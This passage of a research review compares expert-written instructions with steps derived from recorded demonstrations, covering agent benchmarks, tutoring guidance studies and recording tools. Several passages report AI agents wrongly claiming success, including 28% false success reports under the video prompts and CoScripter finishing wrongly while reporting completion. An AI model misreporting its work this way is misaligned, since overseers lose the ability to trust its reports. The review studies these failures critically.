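Together, the first four agents completed 75 tasks with the expert prompts and 49 with the video prompts. Their valid failures rose by the same number, 26, so the poorer instructions mostly led agents to stop rather than do damage. But a larger share of their reports of success were wrong, 19 of 68 (28%) with the video prompts compared with 19 of 94 (20%) with the expert prompts.

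The last two agents provide almost no evidence about the prompts, because they failed nearly every task with both. The tasks include opening an application and adding two numbers on a calculator, so missing instructions probably didn't cause the failures. GPT-5.5, a slightly later model, scored 70.4% on a different set of Windows tasks in *UI-Mate*. So GPT-5.4 may have worked badly with the software that connected the agents to the computer.

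Each agent ran only once per task and prompt, so chance could account for some of the differences. Opus's total could fall from 22 to 14 because it lost eight tasks and gained none, which would be unlikely if the prompts were equally good (p = 0.008). It could also fall that far because it lost twelve and gained four, which would be much weaker evidence of a difference between the prompts (p = 0.08). The similar drop in four agents is reassuring, but less so than four separate experiments would be, because all four received the same generated text for each task and one misleading line could have harmed them all.

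### What the video left out and the contract supplied

The recordings contained only the screen image, with mouse clicks highlighted, and no log of keystrokes. If the expert used a keyboard shortcut or reacted to a message that appeared briefly, Gemini had little evidence of it. The experts didn't narrate and nobody edited the generated steps, so some of the loss may come from a poor recording rather than from teaching by demonstration.

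In another respect, the test was generous to the recordings. The task contract fixed the starting state, the correct final state, the values to use, the form of any answer and the changes the agent was allowed to make. Both prompts shared this contract, so the results reflect the quality of the steps, not different definitions of success. The contract also kept accidental details in the recording from becoming part of the definition of a correct result.

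Gemini received the task's parameters and a sample answer along with the video, so it didn't have to work out which recorded values were specific to that case and which were part of the procedure. A clerk's recording of one payment comes without parameters or a sample answer. The video prompts might have done even worse if the agent had also had to infer the approval limit and the permitted changes.

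No agent attempted the tasks with the contract alone, so the study can't show whether the video prompts were better than no steps. It also doesn't measure how closely agents followed the procedure, since the checks cover final states and returned values. Eleven of the 28 tasks, such as looking up a patient, aren't meant to change anything. Most tasks are a single defined operation, so they test whether the steps lead to the right place in the software but hardly test whether a recording can convey when to make an exception.

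### Guidance from tutors and guidance from their replies

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, text from examples did better than text from experts. Cho, Funk and colleagues used an existing collection of 700 online exchanges in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics. Each includes a novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert would have given. In one, a child says that Mike, who has four cookies and eats three, has ten left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

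The people who collected these exchanges had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and had turned the answers into a three-step framework. The tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, but no rules for choosing between them.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. One of the resulting texts has eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write guidance without seeing any exchanges, and guidance based on the same exchanges but limited to three steps.

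In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also graded its own replies for sounding human.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.84 |
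| Framework from expert interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without examples | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Written from 320 examples, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written from 320 examples, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 |

GPT-4o scored 0.246 higher with the guidance written from examples without a limit than with the experts' framework. That guidance also reduced the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 more than the framework did, and novices who used it scored about as well as the experts. But when GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the same examples into three steps, the resulting guidance helped novices no more than the framework did.

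All the novices also saw three sample exchanges with expert replies during their training, so the group without guidance had demonstrations but no text. That group had the largest gap. Guidance from the 320 examples, with a short explanation of how it applied to the samples, reduced the gap by 0.93, so these beginners did better when they were also told what to look for in the samples.

### What the tutoring scores measured

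About 60% of the advantage in GPT-4o's replies came from higher scores for caring. The two kinds of guidance did not differ statistically significantly in usefulness in either experiment. With the guidance from examples, about 60% of the novices' replies began with something like "Good try", an opening that guidance requires. In the experts' framework, encouragement is just one option in a long list.

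A warmer tone has some value for a child who has made a mistake, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4o had recovered how experts diagnose errors. The experts' own replies scored 0.675 lower than GPT-4o's replies with the derived guidance, so a higher score can't mean a closer match to what experts do. To measure how closely GPT-4o followed the experts' procedure, the researchers would have had to check whether it chose the same kind of help as the expert for the same mistake.

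GPT-4o also wrote the guidance and the replies that it graded in the first experiment. The main results held when Grok 4 Fast did the grading, so they probably don't just reflect GPT-4o favoring its own style. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71). The correlation was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), so GPT-4o graded the tone of the replies more reliably than their teaching quality.

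Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all the work. Guidance from examples again beat the experts' framework. But with these newer models, there was no significant difference between guidance written with examples and guidance written without them. The models' training may already have covered most of what the 320 exchanges showed about good tutoring, though it does not cover which suppliers a particular company is in dispute with.

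### Why the results differ

The number of examples is an obvious difference, since *LegacyWorld* used one recording per task. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o only one to three exchanges, its guidance led to replies that scored near or below the experts' own. Replies based on guidance written without examples scored about 0.4 points above the experts', but not significantly so. A few examples may have led the model to rely on accidental features, much as a single payment could lead an agent to adopt the wrong rule. Larger samples gave steadier and better results, but the repetition with Claude makes it doubtful that the number of examples explains everything.

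The scoring also differs. A tutoring reply that omits one piece of advice may lose a fraction of a point, while an agent that lacks one menu step may fail the whole task. If each task had ten steps and an error in any of them ruined the run, instructions that caused extra errors in just over 4% of steps would be enough to reduce Opus's completed tasks from 22 to 14.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored both the path and the result on 20 kinds of task. To score the path, a model judged how well each run matched a successful one. Runs without a skill averaged 70 out of 100, and runs with a skill written by people averaged 84. But the agent reached the right result in only 10% of cases without a skill and 75% with one. Two specifications can therefore get similar ratings even when an exact test shows a large difference between them.

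The results probably conflict largely because the experts wrote different kinds of instructions. The prompts in *LegacyWorld* specified what the agent should do at each step in a particular program, while the tutoring framework was closer to a set of labels for describing replies. If the clerk's prompt contained only "assess the invoice, select a suitable action and identify its purpose", a model working from recordings could easily improve on it.

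Another test by Cho and colleagues directly supports this explanation. They gave GPT-4o general advice on correcting students, taken from two university websites. The advice did about as well overall as the guidance from 320 examples, though it scored lower on usefulness. People wrote that advice too, so the framework's poor results don't show that experts can't put useful tutoring knowledge into words. The researchers read their results as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but the framework, to which four tutors contributed, may simply have been hard to apply.

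The human-written skills in *SkillLearnBench*, which were detailed, did much better than generated ones. The best generation method closed only about 45% of the gap between having no skill and having a human-written one. The generation methods learned from an agent's own attempts, sometimes with hints from a teacher, rather than from human demonstrations. *SkillLearnBench* includes only tasks that a model could solve with the human-written skill, which guaranteed that those skills would score well.

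Each tutoring example also paired an expert reply with a novice reply to the same mistake, which could help a model separate what experts do from what any tutor would do. A recording of one correct run doesn't include a typical mistake for comparison. No version of the tutoring experiment left out the novice replies, so their effect is unknown.

Skills written from both an agent's successes and its failures are not always better than skills written from failures alone. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote spreadsheet skills from failed runs, successful runs or both. On the main test, the larger of two agents succeeded 49% of the time with a skill from failures and 40% with one from both. The smaller agent succeeded 29% of the time with the skill from failures and 36% with the one from both.

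The same study compared these skills with Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, which people wrote. The official skill raised the larger agent's success rate from 28% to 48% but lowered the smaller one's from 19% to 10%. In the tutoring study, the ranking also reversed with the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, and the experts' framework worked better than any of the guidance the model had written itself. A comparison with one model may therefore not hold for another. The agents in *LegacyWorld* are no longer the best available, and a newer model might lose less when turning a video into steps.

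### Showing a style

Tone may also be easier to show than to describe. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) had 16 people edit emails written by GPT-4 until they were satisfied. The researchers compared prompts that the participants had written themselves with several methods that used the edited emails as demonstrations.

DITTO trains the model to prefer a person's demonstrations to its own drafts. In pairwise comparisons of the resulting emails, DITTO's win rate was 27.9 percentage points higher than that of the self-written prompts and 23.9 points higher than that of prompts containing the same kind of demonstrations. So putting demonstrations in the prompt gained about 4 points over a written prompt, and most of the benefit came from training.

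This study compares people's own prompts with their own examples, which neither 2026 study does. But an email has no hidden approval step, and a reader can see at once whether the tone is right. The result fits the tutoring study better than it fits the clerk's problem. It suggests recording or collecting examples to show things like how to phrase a message to a supplier, and writing out the rule about disputed invoices.

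### Combining text with examples

An expert can combine written and demonstrated specifications. In *Trace2Skill*, a model also revised Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill after studying an agent's successful and failed runs. The larger agent's success rate then rose from 48% to 70%, well above its rate with any skill the model had written without the human text. However, the model could compare the failed runs with correct answers, which recordings of ordinary office work seldom include.

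*OmegaUse-SOP* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2026) combined human demonstrations with written rules for PVsyst, a program for designing solar power plants. The system recorded an expert's actions and had a model describe each step. Users then added rules, such as when to clear a field or verify a setting, and marked which values should change between tasks. The researchers included this stage because they thought screenshots and action logs can't fully reveal the knowledge behind professional work.

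Three models each completed between one and three of five tasks with only a short instruction, and all five with the demonstration and the rules. These figures count the best of three attempts, so an agent that succeeds on half its attempts would pass a task 87.5% of the time.

The models also received the rules and the demonstration together, with no group given the rules alone, and users could write new rules after watching the agent fail. When Qwen3-VL received the raw log without the descriptions of each step, it completed two tasks instead of five. The study supports turning clicks into meaningful descriptions, but it can't show whether an expert could have achieved the same result with written instructions alone.

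### What a decisive test would hold fixed

*UI-Mate* tested the same agent on 33 office tasks with and without a demonstration, running each task three times per condition. The instruction, starting state, step limit and automatic check were the same in both conditions. With a demonstration, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. The demonstrations were successful runs of the same tasks by a stronger agent, so the result doesn't show how well a person's recording would help with a new case.

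One of its examples, from a separate set of tasks in game-making software, shows why an expert-written alternative is necessary. The agent attached a bullet to only one copy of a character when it had no demonstration, but changed the template for all copies when it had one. A written instruction to edit the template might have worked just as well, but no group received one.

For the clerk's job, a test could give every agent the same short request and vary only what comes with it:

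| What the agent also receives | What this group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows what the model does by default |
| Steps a model wrote from the request alone | Separates the value of a checklist from the value of expert knowledge |
| The clerk's own written instructions | Tests writing |
| Steps a model wrote from the clerk's recordings | Tests demonstration |
| Both the instructions and the recordings' steps | Tests whether each fills the other's gaps |

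The same clerks should both write out the procedure and record it, with equal time for each. Half should write first, because recording a procedure may remind them of a rule they would otherwise have left out. Both methods should also use the same background information. If the model that reads the recording receives the approval limit separately, the test no longer measures whether the recording conveyed it.

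The effect of format should be tested separately. A model could rewrite the clerk's instructions and the steps from the recordings in the same layout and at similar lengths, without adding rules. The test should also include the original versions, because a person's choice of format may be part of what makes one method better. The three-step limit in the tutoring study changed the results enough to justify this extra work.

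The researchers should vary the number and choice of recordings, because one ordinary payment, fifty ordinary payments and five payments chosen to show exceptions would answer different questions. They should also have the model write several texts from each set of recordings, and run the agent several times with each text. A simple comparison needs nearly 400 independent runs per group to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standards. Repeating the same few invoices 400 times would not be enough, because the test also has to cover different cases.

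In *Work2Skill*, the agent that wrote the skills couldn't try them out or see the test results before it finished. A new experiment could keep that restriction or allow revisions, as long as both methods had the same number of rounds of revision and the final test used fresh invoices.

Those invoices should mix ordinary cases with ones that test each of the clerk's rules, and include one from a new supplier. A program could separately check the payments, the order of steps and any unwanted changes. If a decision needs a human judge, the judge shouldn't know whether the agent worked from a recording or from the clerk's own words.

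## User studies and tools in use

Researchers or experts prepared most of the specifications in these comparisons. A clerk would have to prepare their own, and would probably stop once the result looked good enough. Only a few studies have examined how ordinary users prepare specifications.

### Turning a demonstration into an editable graph

ALLOY, the browser extension by Li and colleagues, turns a demonstration into a graph of subtasks. It records clicks, selected and typed text, submitted forms and visited pages, along with details of the page elements involved. One language model extracts the user's goal, constraints and specific values from this log, while another lists the actions and divides them into phases. A third model combines the results into a graph. Each node has a prompt that covers the subtask's purpose, inputs, outputs, starting conditions and steps, and what to do if something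 is missing from the page.

The graph appears in a panel beside the web page. Users can add, delete or reconnect nodes, rewrite a node's prompt, or record that part again. When they run the workflow, a separate agent carries out each node after the nodes it depends on have finished. To reuse the workflow for a similar task, such as planning a trip to New York instead of Chicago, users type what has changed. ALLOY then replaces the old values with placeholders and fills in the new values.

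Two of the instructions that ALLOY gives its models could cause the workflow to omit the clerk's bank check. The model that builds the graph has to use as few nodes as possible, so it might merge the check into a node called "Pay the invoice". The model that adapts a workflow to a new task has to leave out detailed steps and keep a general description, so the adapted workflow might no longer mention the payment history.

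### What the ALLOY study found

Li and colleagues tested ALLOY with 12 people aged 20 to 24, 11 of whom had used web agents before. The tasks were writing social media posts about a trip (easy), planning a weekend trip (medium) and gathering news about US visa rules (hard). Each person did one task by demonstration, one by prompting a single agent and one by building a graph by hand, so only four people tried each combination of task and method. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the participant was satisfied with the outcome.

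| Satisfied on the first attempt | Demonstration | Prompt | Hand-built workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Trip planning | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| News gathering | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The results of the first attempts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that demonstration "outperformed" both alternatives in capturing users' intent and procedural preferences. Demonstration did slightly worse than hand-built workflows and slightly better than prompts, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Its lead over prompts comes entirely from the easy task. On the two harder tasks, demonstration satisfied five of eight people and prompting six of eight, although Li and colleagues write that the advantages of demonstration emerged as tasks became more complex.

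The participants' ratings are more favourable to demonstration. For the two harder tasks, they gave these averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Demonstration | Prompt | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience | 6.13 | 4.00 | 0.015 |
| Ease of setting up the task | 6.38 | 4.50 | 0.034 |
| Cognitive demand (lower is better) | 1.75 | 3.50 | 0.037 |
| Own sense of success | 6.13 | 4.63 | 0.041 |

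Ratings of mental demand, time pressure, workload and stress did not differ significantly. With eight ratings and eight people per method, none of the four differences in the table would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The differences still suggest that people may find it less taxing to demonstrate a complicated task than to write a prompt for it, and a clerk who finds writing tiresome may write very little.

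The study doesn't clearly separate the effect of demonstrating a task from that of describing it. People who built a workflow by hand also specified the task in words, but they divided it into steps and gave each step its own agent. In the prompt condition, one agent had to do everything. Putting the whole task in a single block of text may therefore have made the prompts less effective, and one participant said that breaking up the task was much easier than "writing a bunch of prompt all at once".

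Several participants began demonstrating without a complete plan. Starting this way can help people who work out what they want while doing the task, but the recording doesn't show whether a choice was a settled preference or made on the spot. For example, it will show the clerk paying one of two equally urgent invoices first, even if the clerk has never thought about which should come first.

Users corrected the workflows before and after running them. One user reconnected two independent subtasks to run in parallel after seeing that ALLOY had put them in sequence. Another noticed wrong departure information in the result and corrected the prompt of the node responsible. When a workflow failed badly, users repaired the connections and added nodes with their own prompts. Only two of the 12 users noticed the graph changing during their demonstrations, so showing users an interpretation while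 they record doesn't ensure that they will check it.

All 12 participants adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two attempts. None of them tried this with a prompt or a hand-built workflow, so the study can't show that demonstrations are easier to reuse.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALLOY's workflows have no conditions, loops or error recovery, although elsewhere they present conditional branches as an advantage of graphs. The clerk could type "if the invoice is over 5,000 euros, send it to the manager" into a node's prompt, and the agent might well follow it, but the rule would then come from the written prompt rather than the demonstration.

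### Why earlier recorders failed to catch on

By 2008, programming by demonstration had produced many research papers but no widely used product. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) drew on user studies and informal feedback about three systems to argue that poor usability was a critical barrier to adoption.

The text editor SMARTedit kept every rule that fit the user's examples. If a user made a mistake while demonstrating, no rule might fit, and the user had to start again. Users also wanted to correct a wrong rule directly instead of supplying more examples. Sheepdog learned to repair laptops' network settings from recordings of experts, but it stored the procedure as a statistical model that nobody could read. System administrators feared that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau observes that users quickly lose faith in a system that is right 99%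 of the time if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

CoScripter, the third system, recorded actions in a web browser as readable steps such as "click the Search button", which users could edit as text. It sometimes misinterpreted a step, did the wrong thing and still reported that it had completed the script. Few users watched closely enough to notice. Current agents can read a screen much better, but in the handbook tests they made the same kind of false report.

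In *CoScripter*, Leshed, Haber and colleagues followed the tool's use in a large company for more than ten months. Of the 601 employees who tried it, 54 (9%) were active users at the time of the study and another 43 had been active earlier. The researchers asked the others why they had stopped, and 23 people gave reasons related to the tool. Ten mentioned unreliability, seven said their jobs didn't include enough suitable tasks, and five needed features it lacked, most commonly parameters, repetition and branching. Five of the eight users the researchers interviewed also wanted more advanced features, including conditions.

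Several of the tasks people kept automating involved few decisions. One employee used CoScripter to check two voicemail inboxes, and another used it to fill in the same form 20 to 30 times a day. In earlier interviews, an employee had complained about paying a networking bill with "the same values every month". A recording suits that bill, but the clerk's invoices come from different suppliers and sometimes need different treatment.

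CoScripter could also leave a decision to the user. If a step contained the word "you", the script paused until the user had carried it out. The clerk could insert "you compare the account numbers" before the payment without having to explain what makes an invoice look suspicious. Without conditions, though, the script would also have to pause on every invoice so the clerk could decide whether the manager needed to see it.

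Some users valued the recordings as text. One manager copied the recorded steps into emails to colleagues instead of writing instructions. Another quickly recorded two scripts for 7,000 employees, but then needed two to three hours to make them work for everyone.

### Adding words to a recording

Some designs combine demonstrations with language. Li, Mitchell and Myers (2021), in *Demonstration + Natural Language*, point out that each can clarify the other: words can give the reason for an action, and a demonstration can settle what vague words refer to. For the clerk, the additions might work like this:

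| What the clerk adds to the recording | Decision it could supply |
|---|---|
| A spoken comment: "I'm checking that the account number is the same as last time" | Compare the bank details |
| An explanation while pointing to a field: "This mark means we're in dispute" | Which suppliers to skip |
| A correction to the drafted steps: "Take the earliest due date, not the top row" | The order of payment |
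| An answer to "Would you pay a much larger invoice the same way?" | Send invoices over 5,000 euros to the manager |
| An answer to "Does the limit apply to each invoice or to the supplier's total?" | A case the clerk had not yet decided |

Li, Azaria and Myers built *SUGILITE*, a phone assistant that let users demonstrate a task when it didn't know how to carry out a spoken command. It generalised the recording using the wording of the command and the structure of the app's screens. If the clerk said "pay the Brandt invoice" and then demonstrated the payment, a system of this kind could work out that the supplier's name will change from one payment to the next. Li, Mitchell and Myers, in *Interactive Task Learning from GUI-Grounded Natural Language Instructions and Demonstrations*, also let users clarify a demonstrated action by talking about what was on the screen. This addresses the data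 description problem, but only for steps that the user performs.

Pumice, an extension of the same assistant, starts with the spoken description. The user states the task and its conditions, and Pumice asks about any concept or procedure that hasn't been defined. The user can answer in words, point to a value in an app or demonstrate the missing procedure. Starting with speech lets the user state a rule for a case that isn't on the screen that day.

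To prepare the design of the system in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) asked 58 people to tell an agent how to handle tasks with conditions, such as playing different music at different times of day. Of those who saw no app screen, 33% used unclear concepts such as "daytime", compared with 9% of those who saw a screenshot with an arrow pointing to the relevant value. This result is optimistic because in ordinary use nobody would have marked the relevant value in advance.

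In 18% of 39 descriptions, people also gave only one side of a condition and didn't specify what to do otherwise, even though the researchers expected it and all the examples had included it. A clerk who says "pay if the account number matches" similarly leaves out what to do when it doesn't match, which is the part that protects the company. Pumice's interface therefore guides users to specify the other case. Ten users successfully tested the system on four tasks in a laboratory study, but that is weak evidence about the rules people would forget in their own work.

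### Questions from the agent

Dango, a tool for cleaning data tables, asks multiple-choice questions when a user's instructions are ambiguous (Chen, Case and colleagues, *Dango*, 2025). In one example, a user deletes a column from one table, and Dango asks whether to make the same change to another. When the user asks it to remove rows with "an excessive amount" of missing values, it asks for a threshold. The user can choose an option or type a different answer. Dango then writes a program and describes it step by step in plain language, and the user can edit the description to change the program.

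Chen and colleagues tested three versions with 38 people. Each person used all three, with a different task for each. Every version accepted demonstrations and typed messages. The basic version summarised the program in free text, the next had editable steps, and the full version added questions.

| | Basic version | Editable steps | Editable steps and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program correct | 43% | 51% | 66% |
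| Average time to correct a wrong first program | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 41 s | 2 min 25 s |
| Found demonstrating convenient | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Found typing instructions convenient | 74% | 82% | 89% |

With the full version, people finished in 3 minutes 30 seconds on average, 32% faster than with editable steps alone and 45% faster than with the basic version. Among those who answered a question, 62% got a correct program on the first attempt. Questions therefore seem to help without taking long to answer. But the participants already knew the answers because they had read a description of the correct result. The study shows that questions can draw out decisions users have in mind but failed to express; it didn't test whether they help with decisions users have forgotten or never made.

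The ratings of demonstration are very different from those in the ALLOY study, where participants found it natural. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Planning a trip in a browser is a series of visible actions, whereas cleaning a table often means applying a rule to many rows. Chen and colleagues point out that a rule like "delete a row only if more than a quarter of its values are missing" is hard to demonstrate. The clerk's approval limit is a rule of this kind, while finding the payment history is more like browsing.

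Dango asks about things that are unclear in what the user has done or said. A similar tool for the clerk might therefore never ask about disputes, and an interviewer that only follows up on the clerk's answers has the same weakness.

Even good answer options don't cover every case. When two of Dango's developers tried it on 24 further tasks, one judged 87% of its questions helpful and the other 94%, but they typed their own answers to about a quarter of the questions instead of choosing an option.

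### Reviewing the inferred steps

*AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a review between recording a workflow and using it. Software first drafts a description of each recorded step and suggests which typed text may vary. A person or another agent then looks at the screenshots and confirms what the workflow does, why each step is there and which text can safely change. The reviewer can't add, remove or reorder actions. If the recording is wrong, the user should record it again.

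The clerk could use this review to label step 6 "compare the account number with the last payment". But AppAgent-Claw replays the recorded actions without a language model, so it couldn't act on the label. It would open the last payment and carry on without comparing anything. It would also look for the part of the screen that resembled the recorded invoice and, if it found no match, might click the same position and pay whichever invoice was there.

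Song and colleagues replayed five short workflows, such as creating a note and playing favourite songs, ten times each on one Mac. All 50 replays succeeded, as did 36 more with screen changes such as dark mode and zoom. The results support simple recordings for fixed tasks on the same machine. They provide little evidence about the review, because the researchers didn't run a user study or test what reviewers would miss. A reviewing agent may also be no better than the drafting software at inferring why a person did something.

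The review could be more useful if the draft stated what the recording leaves unresolved. *Work2Skill* instructs the agent that writes a skill to include a conditional check or an explicit limitation when it can't resolve an uncertainty. If the draft says "the recording does not cover a changed account number", the clerk has a specific question to answer. A clerk who sees only ten correct, fluently written steps can more easily approve them without thinking about the missing case.

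### Current products

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine recording with written or spoken additions. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documentation, Codex observes the user's actions and the window content it needs to learn the workflow. It then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, its inputs, its steps and how to verify the result. OpenAI asks users to state their goal and the inputs that may vary before recording, and to edit the skill afterwards.

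OpenAI recommends the feature for workflows that are repetitive or easier to show than to describe. It says the feature works best when the steps are stable and the success criteria are clear. Its examples include filing an expense and downloading a recurring report, which resemble the tasks that employees automated with CoScripter. For the clerk, the success criteria are the difficult part. A drafted skill might check that the invoice is marked as paid, but the invoice would also be marked as paid if the money went to a fraudster.

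With Anthropic's "Record a skill", Claude reviews the recording and proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving or dismissing it. If the recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude may propose changes to that one instead. The clerk could record an ordinary payment first and a 7,000-euro invoice later, then check whether the revised skill includes both paths. Neither company advises users in its instructions to record contrasting cases, although the teaching experiments suggest this would help.

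The two companies' documentation gives no figures on how often recorded skills succeed or how much users have to correct them. *Automate Tasks With Claude's "Record a Skill" Feature*, from the newsletter The Rundown AI, offers one anecdotal trial, in which the newsletter's testers recorded themselves uploading a large video to YouTube in Safari. Claude learned the steps, but Safari didn't support the browser actions it needed, and the route through Chrome couldn't handle the large file. The newsletter recommends recording the task first and then letting Claude help choose a method it can run. That is sensible for an upload, but if the clerk's agent switched from the accounting screens to another method, someone would have to make sure the new method still included the bank check.

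### What a recording exposes

A recorder can capture information unrelated to the procedure. Anthropic warns users not to type passwords or display sensitive information, because the recording includes everything on the screen. Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio, but screenshots remain in the task until the user deletes the task. OpenAI advises users to enter realistic inputs but avoid secrets and sensitive data.

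CoScripter's users had similar concerns when sharing scripts with colleagues. Three interviewees kept scripts private because the scripts contained details such as telephone numbers. Others stored confidential values separately so they could share the steps without sharing a PIN. Li and colleagues suggest that future versions of ALLOY could process recordings on the user's own device, remove sensitive fields and let users control what the system stores.

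Removing sensitive fields from a recording could also remove evidence of the procedure. The account numbers in the clerk's recording are confidential, but without them the software is less likely to detect that the clerk compared them. The clerk could instead record the task in a test copy of the accounting system with invented suppliers, or type the rule without revealing any account numbers.
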